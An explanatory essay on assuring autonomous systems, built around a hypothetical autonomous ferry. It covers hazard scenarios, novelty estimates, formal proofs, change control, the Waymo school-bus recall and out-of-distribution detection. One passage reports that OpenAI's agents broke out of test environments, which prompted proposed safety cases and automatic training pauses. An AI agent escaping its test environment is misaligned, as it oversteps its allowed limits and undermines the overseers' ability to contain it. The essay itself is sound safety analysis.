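| Known | Area 1: a buoy in clear weather | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: a kind of sail that nobody has tested but the detector recognises | Area 3: a kayak at dusk |

Engineers try to make Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) small enough to accept. They look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that reveal a weakness in the system. When testers discover that low sun blinds the camera, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The engineers may then move it to Area 1 (known scenarios that are not hazardous) by adding a radar check or forbidding automatic docking at that time of day. Before release, they must also argue that the scenarios still in Area 3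 are sufficiently unlikely.

Testing finds common triggering conditions first, so the total risk can stay high even when each remaining condition is very rare. Suppose the strait has 200 triggering conditions that nobody has thought of, and each turns up on average once in 50,000 crossings, so one of them turns up about once in 250 crossings. A trial of 5,000 crossings, which takes 125 days, would reveal about 19 of them. If the engineers fixed all 19, one of the other 181 would still turn up about once in 276 crossings. If a single condition turned up once in 250 crossings and caused all the risk, the trial would almost certainly reveal it, and fixing it would remove the whole risk.

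*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) criticises ISO 21448 for giving no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the unknown conditions that remain. Burton and McDermid argue that some unknown conditions always remain in complex systems, and that the hardest to predict involve interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system. They want engineers to build systems that are both robust, so that they cope with foreseen events, and resilient, so that they can absorb unforeseen ones. But a maker who claims that a ferry is resilient still needs evidence, and any test of resilience uses events that a tester has devised.

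Simulation allows many more tests, including ones too dangerous to try with real swimmers. Hawkins and colleagues caution that its results count only if the simulator represents the real world well enough. A simulated strait also contains only what programmers put into it, or what a program can generate from that. If the programmers did not include kayaks, a million simulated crossings would not reveal that the detector misses them.

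A passed test can also mislead. Suppose the ferry slows down near a kayak because a dinghy is approaching from the other side. The log shows a safe crossing, though the detector never found the kayak. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers need to see inside a system's decision-making to tell failures of perception from failures of reasoning or choice. Records of the ferry's decision-making would also show when it succeeded for the wrong reason.

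### Planning for operation outside the domain

The seventh of the eight stages in SACE's current edition (version 1.1, July 2026) concerns operation outside the intended context. Engineers must show that the system detects when it is leaving its operational design domain, remains safe enough outside it, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions.

Noticing the boundary is hard because sensors are noisy and slow, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend working to a tighter limit than the real one. In their example, a drone that can fly in winds of 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of 20, treats anything above 12 as outside its domain. The ferry's owner could similarly set a working limit of 10 metres a second instead of 12. If the wind is between those speeds 5 per cent of the time, the ferry would make two fewer automatic crossings a day.

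To study the transitions, engineers distinguish four states, based on whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Each state can lead to the three others, which gives 12 possible transitions. For example, a ship might switch to automatic control while outside its domain, which should never happen. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a ship that can navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. As the width varies, it may repeatedly hand control to the crew. It might keep control where the channel is too narrow, or give it up in a wide stretch when the crew are not ready. Choosing a route through wider channels would avoid some of these handovers.

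Engineers must then decide what the system should do outside its domain. Returning as quickly as possible is often best, but a ferry caught in a gale may be unable to. Stopping may not be safe either, since a ferry that stops in a shipping lane may be in more danger than one that carries on. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) draws the same lesson about stopping from driverless taxis in San Francisco, which had behaved unexpectedly even within their permitted domain.

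Stage 7 helps an owner prepare for gales, fog and other conditions that are easy to name. It helps less with anything else because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, analysts can study only those aspects of the outside world "which can be imagined". It also does little about the kayak at dusk, because the ferry is still inside its domain and nothing triggers its planned response.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

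The omissions inside the domain would matter less if the engineers knew that few remained. In Stage 8 of SACE, Hawkins and colleagues require testers to justify how well their tests cover the safety requirements, the features of the domain, the operating scenarios and rare but dangerous cases. But *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* criticises SACE for giving little guidance on how to test scenario coverage. Hawkins and colleagues do suggest checking the list of scenarios against records from systems in operation. Engineers can also use such records to estimate what is missing.

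The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded before:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations.

Suppose the owner's staff review video of 20,000 encounters between the ferry and other vessels, people or objects. They sort the encounters into kinds and find 40 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 40/20,000, or 0.2 per cent. If the ferry has five encounters per crossing, it will have a new kind of encounter about once in 100 crossings, or every two and a half days.

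This works because if one of the 20,000 encounters is removed at random, the chance that the other 19,999 include none of the same kind is exactly 40/20,000, since 40 encounters were the only one of their kind. An encounter that comes from the same source tomorrow should have almost the same chance of being new. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of n encounters that are the only one of their kind is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds, and the expected chance that the next encounter is new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. These are nearly equal for large n, and the estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

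The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same source as past ones, so a winter log cannot show how many new kinds the summer will bring. The owner also cannot replace the log with a set of test scenarios, because the testers' choices do not reflect how often things happen on the strait. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that statistical sampling can solve the problem, since the relevant distributions are probably unknown for autonomous systems, even without an adversary. The Good-Turing estimate does not require a known distribution, but it fails if the log and the future service have different distributions.

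Encounters must also be roughly independent. If 30 rowing boats cross the ferry's path during the year's only regatta, they count as a kind seen 30 times, even though they appeared on only one day. They then add nothing to the estimate, although other one-day events may be just as likely next month. Counting each kind at most once a day and dividing by the number of days would give the chance that a given day brings something new, but with far fewer observations.

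The answer also depends on how the staff define a kind. If they group 28 of the 40 rare encounters as "small craft", only 12 kinds seen once remain, and the estimate drops to 0.06 per cent even though the encounters are the same. The log must also be independent of the ferry's own detector, because a log built from the detector's output would omit any encounter it missed. The staff in this example therefore reviewed the video themselves.

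Even with a perfect log, the owner could put a limit only on how often new kinds of encounter appear, not on how much harm they do. If one new kind in 100 is dangerous to the ferry or those around it, a dangerous one will turn up once in 10,000 crossings; if half are, once in 200. The owner could count how many of the 40 rare encounters the ferry handled badly. If it handled two badly, the owner could estimate a 0.01 per cent chance that the next encounter will be both new and badly handled, though an estimate from two cases is very uncertain. If it handled none badly, the owner would again be reasoning from a record without failures, with the same limits as before. Familiar kinds of encounter can also do harm, like the yellow buoy that the detector misses.

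### What a proof can cover

A test samples the possible cases, whereas a proof covers every case in a mathematical model. Suppose engineers want to prove that the ferry always stops before a fixed obstacle. It takes two seconds to react and then slows by 0.15 metres a second every second, so from a speed of v it needs

2v + v²/0.3 metres

to stop. At 3 metres a second, that is 6 + 30 = 36 metres. If the radar detects every obstacle at 50 metres and the speed never exceeds 3 metres a second, the ferry always stops in time.

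This proof covers obstacles that nobody has thought of. For example, the ferry would stop for a drifting piano as long as the radar detected it at 50 metres. An unforeseen event can still fall within a class that the model describes, although Vassev and Hinchey are right that engineers cannot model-check unforeseen behaviour. They suggest that designers of adaptive systems should handle classes of behaviour, because there are too many individual possibilities to list. They add that designers then have to ask whether the classes are complete.

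The proof applies only when its assumptions are true. With a current of 1 metre a second behind it, the ferry moves over the ground at 4 metres a second and needs 61 metres to stop, which is more than the radar's 50 metres. The algebra is correct, but the model assumes still water. The assumption about the radar may also be false, for instance if a wooden kayak reflects too little of the signal.

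Engineers can also prove that a system meets the wrong requirement. A ferry that never leaves the pier satisfies the requirement, and so does one that stops short of a buoy but in front of a tanker. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask engineers to justify that the formal requirement captures the intended one and that the model represents the real system and its surroundings. They recommend using formal methods for autonomous systems with caution, and only in combination with testing.

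The ferry's detector is much harder to treat this way than its brakes, because no short formula defines which images contain a swimmer. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, gives several reasons why formal methods have had limited impact on autonomous systems. The surroundings are partly unknown and can change unpredictably, learned components can become excessively complex, and coordination with a human operator can introduce its own failures. For many new kinds of system, engineers also lack clear requirements to verify.

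Proof is still useful for the parts that engineers can model. Vassev and Hinchey argue that formal methods reveal some flaws before anyone builds the system, improve its requirements and help testers generate better test cases. In the ferry example, writing out the proof makes the assumption about speed explicit, which gives the engineers a reason to test the ferry in a current. But Vassev and Hinchey do not believe anyone can guarantee that an autonomous system will be completely safe.

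### Testing the monitor and the ferry together

All of these methods concern the machine, but the human monitor may have to deal with whatever the engineers missed. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, observe that certification in civil aviation already relies heavily on human pilots to deal with untested conditions. They propose training and testing the human and the machine together, in as many scenarios as feasible, before the system enters service. The monitor would learn how the system behaves, and the testers would see whether she trusts it appropriately.

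The training begins with basic information about what the system is for, how it senses its surroundings and how it divides the work with its operator. Scenarios start simple and get harder as the operator improves. At first, an instructor or a program might slow events down, point out important information or suggest why the system did something odd. The operator gets less of this help as she gains skill, and trainers may ask her to explain her decisions. Some scenarios should include poor communications, conflicting goals or faulty sensor data, so that she sees how the system behaves near its limits. Afterwards, she could query the system about why it acted as it did.

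Lyons and colleagues base the proposal on evidence that experts judge a system's trustworthiness better than novices do, because experts understand how it works. Few people are experts on a new system during certification, so training has to produce them quickly. Lyons and colleagues also cite research in which varied practice helped people adapt to new situations.

On the ferry, simulated scenarios could prepare a monitor for rare events that she would otherwise learn about too late. She could see the early switch to docking mode on her first morning. If each exercise covered only the last three minutes of a crossing, she could practise 40 approaches in two hours. But if something went wrong in all 40, she might come to expect trouble far too often, so the trainers should include normal approaches and tell her how common each problem is.

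Joint testing also gives evidence about Tate's third criterion, whether people will dependably use the system correctly. If eight out of ten monitors push the lever briefly and wrongly think they have the helm, the owner has found a flaw that no test of the software alone would reveal.

Practice may also be a safer basis for trust than explanations. Lyons and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building and then offered to lead them out in an emergency. When it had made mistakes on the way in, people tended not to follow it out. An apology or explanation right after the mistakes made no difference, but the same words just before people decided whether to follow it restored their trust completely, even though the robot had not become any better at finding its way. A well-timed apology from a ferry could also restore a monitor's trust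 without any improvement in the ferry.

Somebody still has to imagine the scenarios, so the monitor cannot rehearse an event that everybody overlooked. She may recognise that the ferry is behaving unlike anything in her training, which would be a good reason to take the helm, but she may not be able to do so in time.

### False confidence and the search for defeating evidence

An assurance case can leave people more confident than they should be. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants approval. They start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it, and they may produce a long, orderly document that makes it look as if somebody has thought of everything. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in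 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Burton and McDermid use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubts about an assurance case, including its evidence, its reasoning and whether it will stay valid. They expect such doubts to be significant whenever a maker argues that unknown triggering conditions are rare. They also expect the doubts to grow with the system's complexity, which would make the argument weakest for the complex systems that most need it.

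Defenders of assurance cases reply that the people who write them should search for defeating evidence, or facts that would undermine the case, and record what they find. Suppose the ferry's case claims that the detector finds small boats at dusk, because it found 98 per cent of those in 2,000 test images. A video of a missed kayak would count directly against the claim. Evidence that the test images came from the same evenings as the training images would make the 98 per cent less trustworthy. If all the images showed boats with sails, the figure could be accurate but would be little evidence that the detector finds kayaks. Hawkins and colleagues already require engineers to do part of this search by validating the list of hazardous scenarios, for example through an independent review or further analysis that may expose problems in the original work.

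How much an unsuccessful search should reassure an authority depends on how good the search was. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the case contains a serious flaw. If reviewers would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 3.2 per cent.

If reviewers would find an error in the case only 10 per cent of the time, a review that finds nothing lowers the chance of an error only from 10 to 9.1 per cent. The authority could estimate the reviewers' success rate by planting 20 errors in a copy of the case and counting how many they find. But whoever plants the errors has to think of them first, so the reviewers may be much worse at finding an omission nobody has thought of.

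Reviewers from outside the project can help find questions the engineers missed. Someone from the local kayak club might ask about dusk within minutes, while a second team of software engineers could overlook it for the same reasons as the first. If the engineers cannot answer before the service opens, the authority can narrow the context of the case and have the monitor steer at dusk until they can.

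## How can a system keep its assurance while it changes?

Once somebody asks about kayaks at dusk, the ferry's engineers will probably retrain the detector on pictures of them. But the authority approved the old detector, and the new one might be worse at something else. The authority needs a way to accept such changes without losing the assurance it already had.

### Freezing each version

The simplest way is to freeze the software and approve every new version separately, so that all the evidence applies to a known version. This is the default for medical devices in the United States, where makers generally need a new marketing submission for each significant modification, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

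Aviation authorities have stayed close to this approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that finish learning before they enter service, and left learning in flight for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" systems, which stay the same in service, separately from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Neither document bans learning in flight, but the EASA guidance provides no accepted method for showing that an aircraft that learns in flight is safe.

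Freezing a system keeps a known fault in service while the authority examines the repair. Suppose the ferry makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 crossings, and the engineers expect the new detector to cut this to once in 5,000. Before approving the change, the authority wants 3,000 error-free crossings by an empty sister ship, which take 75 days. During that time, the old version continues to carry passengers and makes three dangerous errors on average, while the new one would have made 0.6.

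Installing the new version at once could still be the worse choice. If there is a 5 per cent chance that retraining has produced a detector that errs once in 50 crossings, the expected number of errors over the same period is

3,000 × (0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 3.6.

Waiting is slightly better in this case, but installing at once is better if the chance of a bad version is below about 4 per cent. An owner who would withdraw the new version after its first error has even more reason to install it early.

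### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices avoid some of this delay. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The maker can then make the changes that the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still require a new application. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

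A plan has three parts, which Vecchione describes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The FDA has no say over ferries, but a similar plan for the retrained detector might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the ferry's owner might write |
|---|---|
| The planned modifications | Retrain the detector up to 12 times a year on new images from the same cameras, so that it finds small boats better at dusk. Leave the planner, the cameras and the weather limits alone. |
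| The method for developing, validating and introducing them | Test each version on 149 new images of small boats, taken on evenings that supplied no training images. Reject it if it misses any boat, or does worse than the old version on the older tests. Install it in port and keep the old version ready. |
| An assessment of their effects | The ferry may stop needlessly more often, which could delay other ships and teach the monitor to ignore alarms. Check both in the simulator before installing. |

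If the engineers later wanted to add a thermal camera, they would have to go back to the authority, because the plan covers only the existing cameras.

The authority is now approving a test instead of a detector, so it has to consider how often the test will be wrong. A version that misses 2 per cent of small boats has about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 149 and passing (0.98¹⁴⁹). If the engineers submitted 12 such versions in a year, each tested on new images, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. With 228 images per test, each bad version would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing, and the yearly figure would fall to 11 per cent. But the longer test would also reject more good versions. A detector that misses one boat in 1,000 would fail it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the shorter test.

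Plans of this kind suit changes that a maker can describe in advance. They help less when an ordinary, well-described change has an effect that nobody thought to assess.

### Updating the assurance case in service

Another possibility is to keep revising the assurance case as data come in from the system in operation. Updating a case is mostly manual work, which is costly and prone to error, according to research cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects, so they redo work they could have kept.

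Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that links each claim in an assurance case to its evidence and assumptions. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. A small supervising program slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it when radiation passes a higher one.

Before the robot enters service, engineers check mathematical models of it. They used one model-checking tool to show, for instance, that the 209-state model of the supervising program could never get stuck. Another tool calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a change to the properties this second tool checks, a plug-in reruns the check and rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case.

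While the system is in service, monitoring programs would check whether the assumptions still hold and estimate how much confidence each claim deserves. A claim whose confidence fell below a set level, such as 0.95, would be reopened for review. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, using estimates of cost and importance to decide where to start.

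On the ferry, one miss could be enough to reopen a claim. Suppose the owner is 99 per cent sure that the detector misses one small boat in 1,000, and otherwise fears that it misses one in 50. After a single miss, Bayes' rule lowers the 99 per cent to

0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 83 per cent.

The figure would rise back above 95 per cent only after 71 small boats in a row without a miss. The calculation also works only if somebody knows about the miss. If the radar and the monitor overlook the kayak as well, the claim stays closed and the owner's confidence keeps rising.

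Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part that works before the system enters service, and have tried it on an illustrative robot. Engineers still have to insert the links for later updates by hand. Automation can also copy a mistake into the assurance case. They describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. Their formula, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], requires only that the robot is at some point in cautious mode while radiation is at the warning level, so a robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next would satisfy it.

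### Widening authority as the record grows

An authority can also limit what an autonomous system may do at first, so that its failures do little harm, and relax the limits as the system's record improves and confidence in it grows. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, suggests this approach.

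MITRE compares this to the extended operations (ETOPS) rules, which limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from a suitable airport. As confidence in an engine's reliability grows, the airline may fly further away. In a simplified calculation, if one engine fails when the aircraft is t hours from an airport, the chance that the other also fails before landing is about λ × t, where λ is its failure rate per hour. With an invented rate of one failure in 20,000 hours, an aircraft one hour away has a risk of one in 20,000. If the record later supports a rate of one in 60,000, the aircraft can be three hours away at the same risk. This assumes that the engines fail independently, which they would not if both were burning contaminated fuel.

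Engines suit this method because, in a longer diversion, the engine does more of what it already does. Some permissions for a ferry are similar, such as making 60 crossings a day instead of 40. Permission to sail at night is different, because the detector has to recognise things in the dark, and a long daytime record hardly shows whether it can.

The limits can also prevent the system from building the record it needs, as when the monitor has to dock by hand every time. Engineers could run the docking controller in the background and compare its commands with hers, but they would still have to work out where the controller's commands would have taken the ferry.

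Airlines already earn permission in this way for engines. MITRE suggests it for autonomous systems only as an approach to consider. A software change also raises the question of how much of the earned authority the new version should keep.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve driving systems before companies use them. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and that it investigates possible defects (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

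In 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and their stop arms out, which is illegal in every state. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Because of the combination, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The older feature had not caused this before the release.

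| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches cars widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first case that Waymo later traced to this fault, a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then proceeds while the stop arm is still out |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a repair |
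| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release the repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | After validating the repair, Waymo installs it in stages on all 3,067 cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations but no collisions. The repaired software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

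Waymo's long driving record had not revealed the problem with stopped school buses. Its driving system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation. NHTSA acted on a media report about a car in Atlanta, while Waymo found its first case through its own monitoring.

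To judge a repair, an investigator has to know which version of the driving system was in use during each incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this. It also asked for every related change since March 2020, including the reason for it, the versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version.

Some incidents don't fit the timing of the August fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six in Atlanta since May, which suggests that the first came before the release. The Austin school district counted 20 citations by 1 December and told CBS News that the latest came after the repair (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

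A later case in Austin had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a car that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The November repair concerned how the car determined whether it was in the way, so it would not necessarily have prevented this. The worker's mistake still counts against the system's trustworthiness under Tate's third criterion.

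In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was fully installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The 3/p rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence such a clean record provides. Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, about one every four days. At that rate, 13 days without a citation would have been good evidence that the repair had some effect. Showing that it had cut the rate to a tenth would take about 128 days without one. Waymo's clean period is roughly that long even excluding the summer holidays. But a car is cited only if somebody catches it, and the company may have changed its software again in the meantime.

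An owner can also narrow a system's authority until such evidence is available. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating in its area while children were getting on and off buses, and said that Waymo refused. But when one of its cars drove into a flooded section of road the following April, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

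### Safety cases for AI training

A large AI model changes throughout its training, so any assurance given during training is about a system that is still learning. OpenAI addressed this in September 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable models learns from rewards for its actions.

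OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI combine approval with ways to withdraw it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the case, each with a veto. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only this training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

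OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies only to a given context. A model in training has no operational setting yet, so the argument has to rest largely on the environment that contains it. By OpenAI's own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

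### When changes come faster than evidence

Critics could object that none of these methods can keep up with a system that changes often, and the mileage figures support that objection for rare failures. At two million miles a week, Waymo would need more than two and a half years to drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatal crashes. The August and November releases were 11 weeks apart, so a version in service for that whole period would collect 22 million miles, or 8 per cent of the required distance.

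The same limit applies to the ferry. A version's own clean record can support a failure rate of one in 400 at best if updates are monthly, and about one in 14 if they are daily. An owner who wants each version's own record to support a rate of one in 1,000 must run each version unchanged for 75 days.

Ten ferries with the same software on similar routes would shorten the wait to seven and a half days, but a bad update would also cause failures faster. A version that fails once in 50 crossings would fail about eight times a day across the ten ferries, compared with less than once a day on one. Installing an update on a few vehicles first limits the harm but makes faults slower to discover. If Waymo had put its August software on only a tenth of its cars, it might have waited six weeks on average for each citation.

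Defenders of frequent updates can reply that some of the evidence for one version still applies to the next. New docking software doesn't affect the evidence about the radar, and engineers can retest the changed parts in a simulator overnight. This reasoning underlies both the FDA's plans and the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, and it is sound when engineers know which claims a change affects.

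Waymo's August release shows how hard that can be to know. The release changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users, but an older rule about priority vehicles made them drive on. An impact analysis that reopened only the claims about prediction would have left the claim about school buses marked as valid. A pre-approved plan for improving prediction, or separate approval of the new version, would have caught the problem only if the tests included cars waiting beside school buses. A gradual increase in authority would at least have limited the number of cars involved, even if nobody had thought of school buses.

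The right pace of change therefore depends on how much harm a bad version could do before somebody noticed. The ferry's owner could reasonably make nightly updates to the program that words passenger announcements. Before updating the swimmer detector, she should wait for the evidence, or have the monitor steer wherever the evidence does not yet justify giving the new version the old one's authority.

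## Can a system detect that it has left its envelope?

Letting the monitor steer where evidence is missing works only if somebody notices in time that the ferry is in such a situation. A wind gauge shows when a gale begins, but no instrument on board shows whether the detector has ever encountered a kayak at dusk.

Engineers use two kinds of check. One compares measurable conditions, such as wind, light and traffic, with the limits of the operational design domain. The other, out-of-distribution detection, compares the learned model's inputs with its training data.

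### Checking the operating conditions

Engineers call a program for the first kind of check an operating-condition monitor. To write its rules, they have to turn words such as "fog" into numbers. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a self-parking car. They started from a hazard, such as the car failing to detect a pedestrian, and traced it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause it. This gave them a list of conditions to measure: light in lux, rain in centimetres an hour, fog as visibility in metres, and speed in kilometres an hour. While the car drives, a program compares live measurements with numerical limits for each condition. The measurements also feed a probability model, which gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no.

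Engineers can verify rules like these fairly easily, but it is harder when an algorithm writes them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used an algorithm to refine the limits from simulated runs, and two rules in their example contradict each other. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 kilometres an hour, while the other accepts speeds above 56.64 kilometres an hour as long as no more than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls in an hour.

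The program also needs an instrument to measure each condition. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their written domain required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the images came with no record of the weather, so their check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude.

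### Passing one check and failing the other

In one experiment, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to the images but left the position data unchanged. The aircraft was still where it should be, so the operating-condition check could not detect the damage. On the ferry, a lens crusted with salt on a fine day would have the same effect, because wind and visibility would be within limits but the images would be unlike anything in the training data.

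Conversely, the ferry can be outside its envelope while its camera images look familiar. On a clear afternoon with a wind of 14 metres a second, the images resemble thousands of training images, but the wind is above the ferry's limit of 12, and nobody has shown that it can stop or dock safely in those conditions. Training data can also include conditions that the written domain excludes. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images available to Dario and colleagues lay inside the domain they had defined, and they removed the rest. If they had trained a network on the full set, many approaches outside the domain would have resembled its training data.

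### Scores from the model's outputs and features

Out-of-distribution detectors turn each input into a number that measures how strange it is, then compare the number with a threshold. The simplest uses the model's own outputs. A classifier computes a score z for each class it knows, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector takes the largest:

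s = max over classes c of exp(z_c) / [sum over all classes k of exp(z_k)].

If the ferry's classifier sorts objects into boats, buoys and swimmers, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give s = 0.94. Scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give s = 0.40, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the image.

This method dates from 2016 and is still hard to beat on many benchmarks, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 therefore also give 0.94, even if scores that low mean that none of the classes fits well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the method measures uncertainty about which known label applies, which is different from novelty. The classifier might confidently label a drifting piano "boat". It gives low confidence to a distant dot that could be a buoy or a swimmer, even though the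 training set may contain hundreds of such dots.

A second family looks inside the network at its features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores. Engineers record the average features μ_c of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image x with features e(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

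d² = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

Dividing by the normal variation gives more weight to a departure in a feature that usually varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a new image differs from the average boat by 2 in each. The first feature adds (2/2)² = 1 to the squared distance, and the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16.

The distance method fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish a new input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it gave them similar features. The method's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random novel image as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, when guessing would score 0.5.

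In larger networks, calculating the distance from only the most useful features raised this figure by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of novelty made the method worse at detecting others, so engineers would have to know in advance which kind to look for. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models, more data and combinations of methods do not remove the basic problem.

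### Reconstruction error and disagreement

Other methods use a separately trained model, such as an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the difference between original and copy serves as the score. Hodge and colleagues note that this is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the familiar data. The method may also miss small objects. A kayak that covers 40 by 10 pixels takes up 0.04 per cent of a 1,280 by 720 image, so it may barely change the error averaged over the whole image.

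A system can also compare the outputs of several models. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) explains that many different models fit the same training data equally well, so there is no reason to trust any single one on inputs far from that data. Models that agree on familiar images may disagree on strange ones. If five versions of the ferry's detector put the chance of a swimmer at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, the spread is a warning even though the average of 0.52 is unremarkable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because five networks trained on the same images may all mistake a kayak for a wave. Running several networks also takes more computing power, and Hodge and colleagues consider the usual approximations insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

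### Conformal thresholds and their guarantee

Whatever the score, somebody has to choose the threshold. Conformal methods derive it from runs that went well, and come with a guarantee about false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version for robots, which would work like this on the ferry:

1. Record M normal crossings that nobody used to train the model.
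2. Find the highest strangeness score in each crossing.
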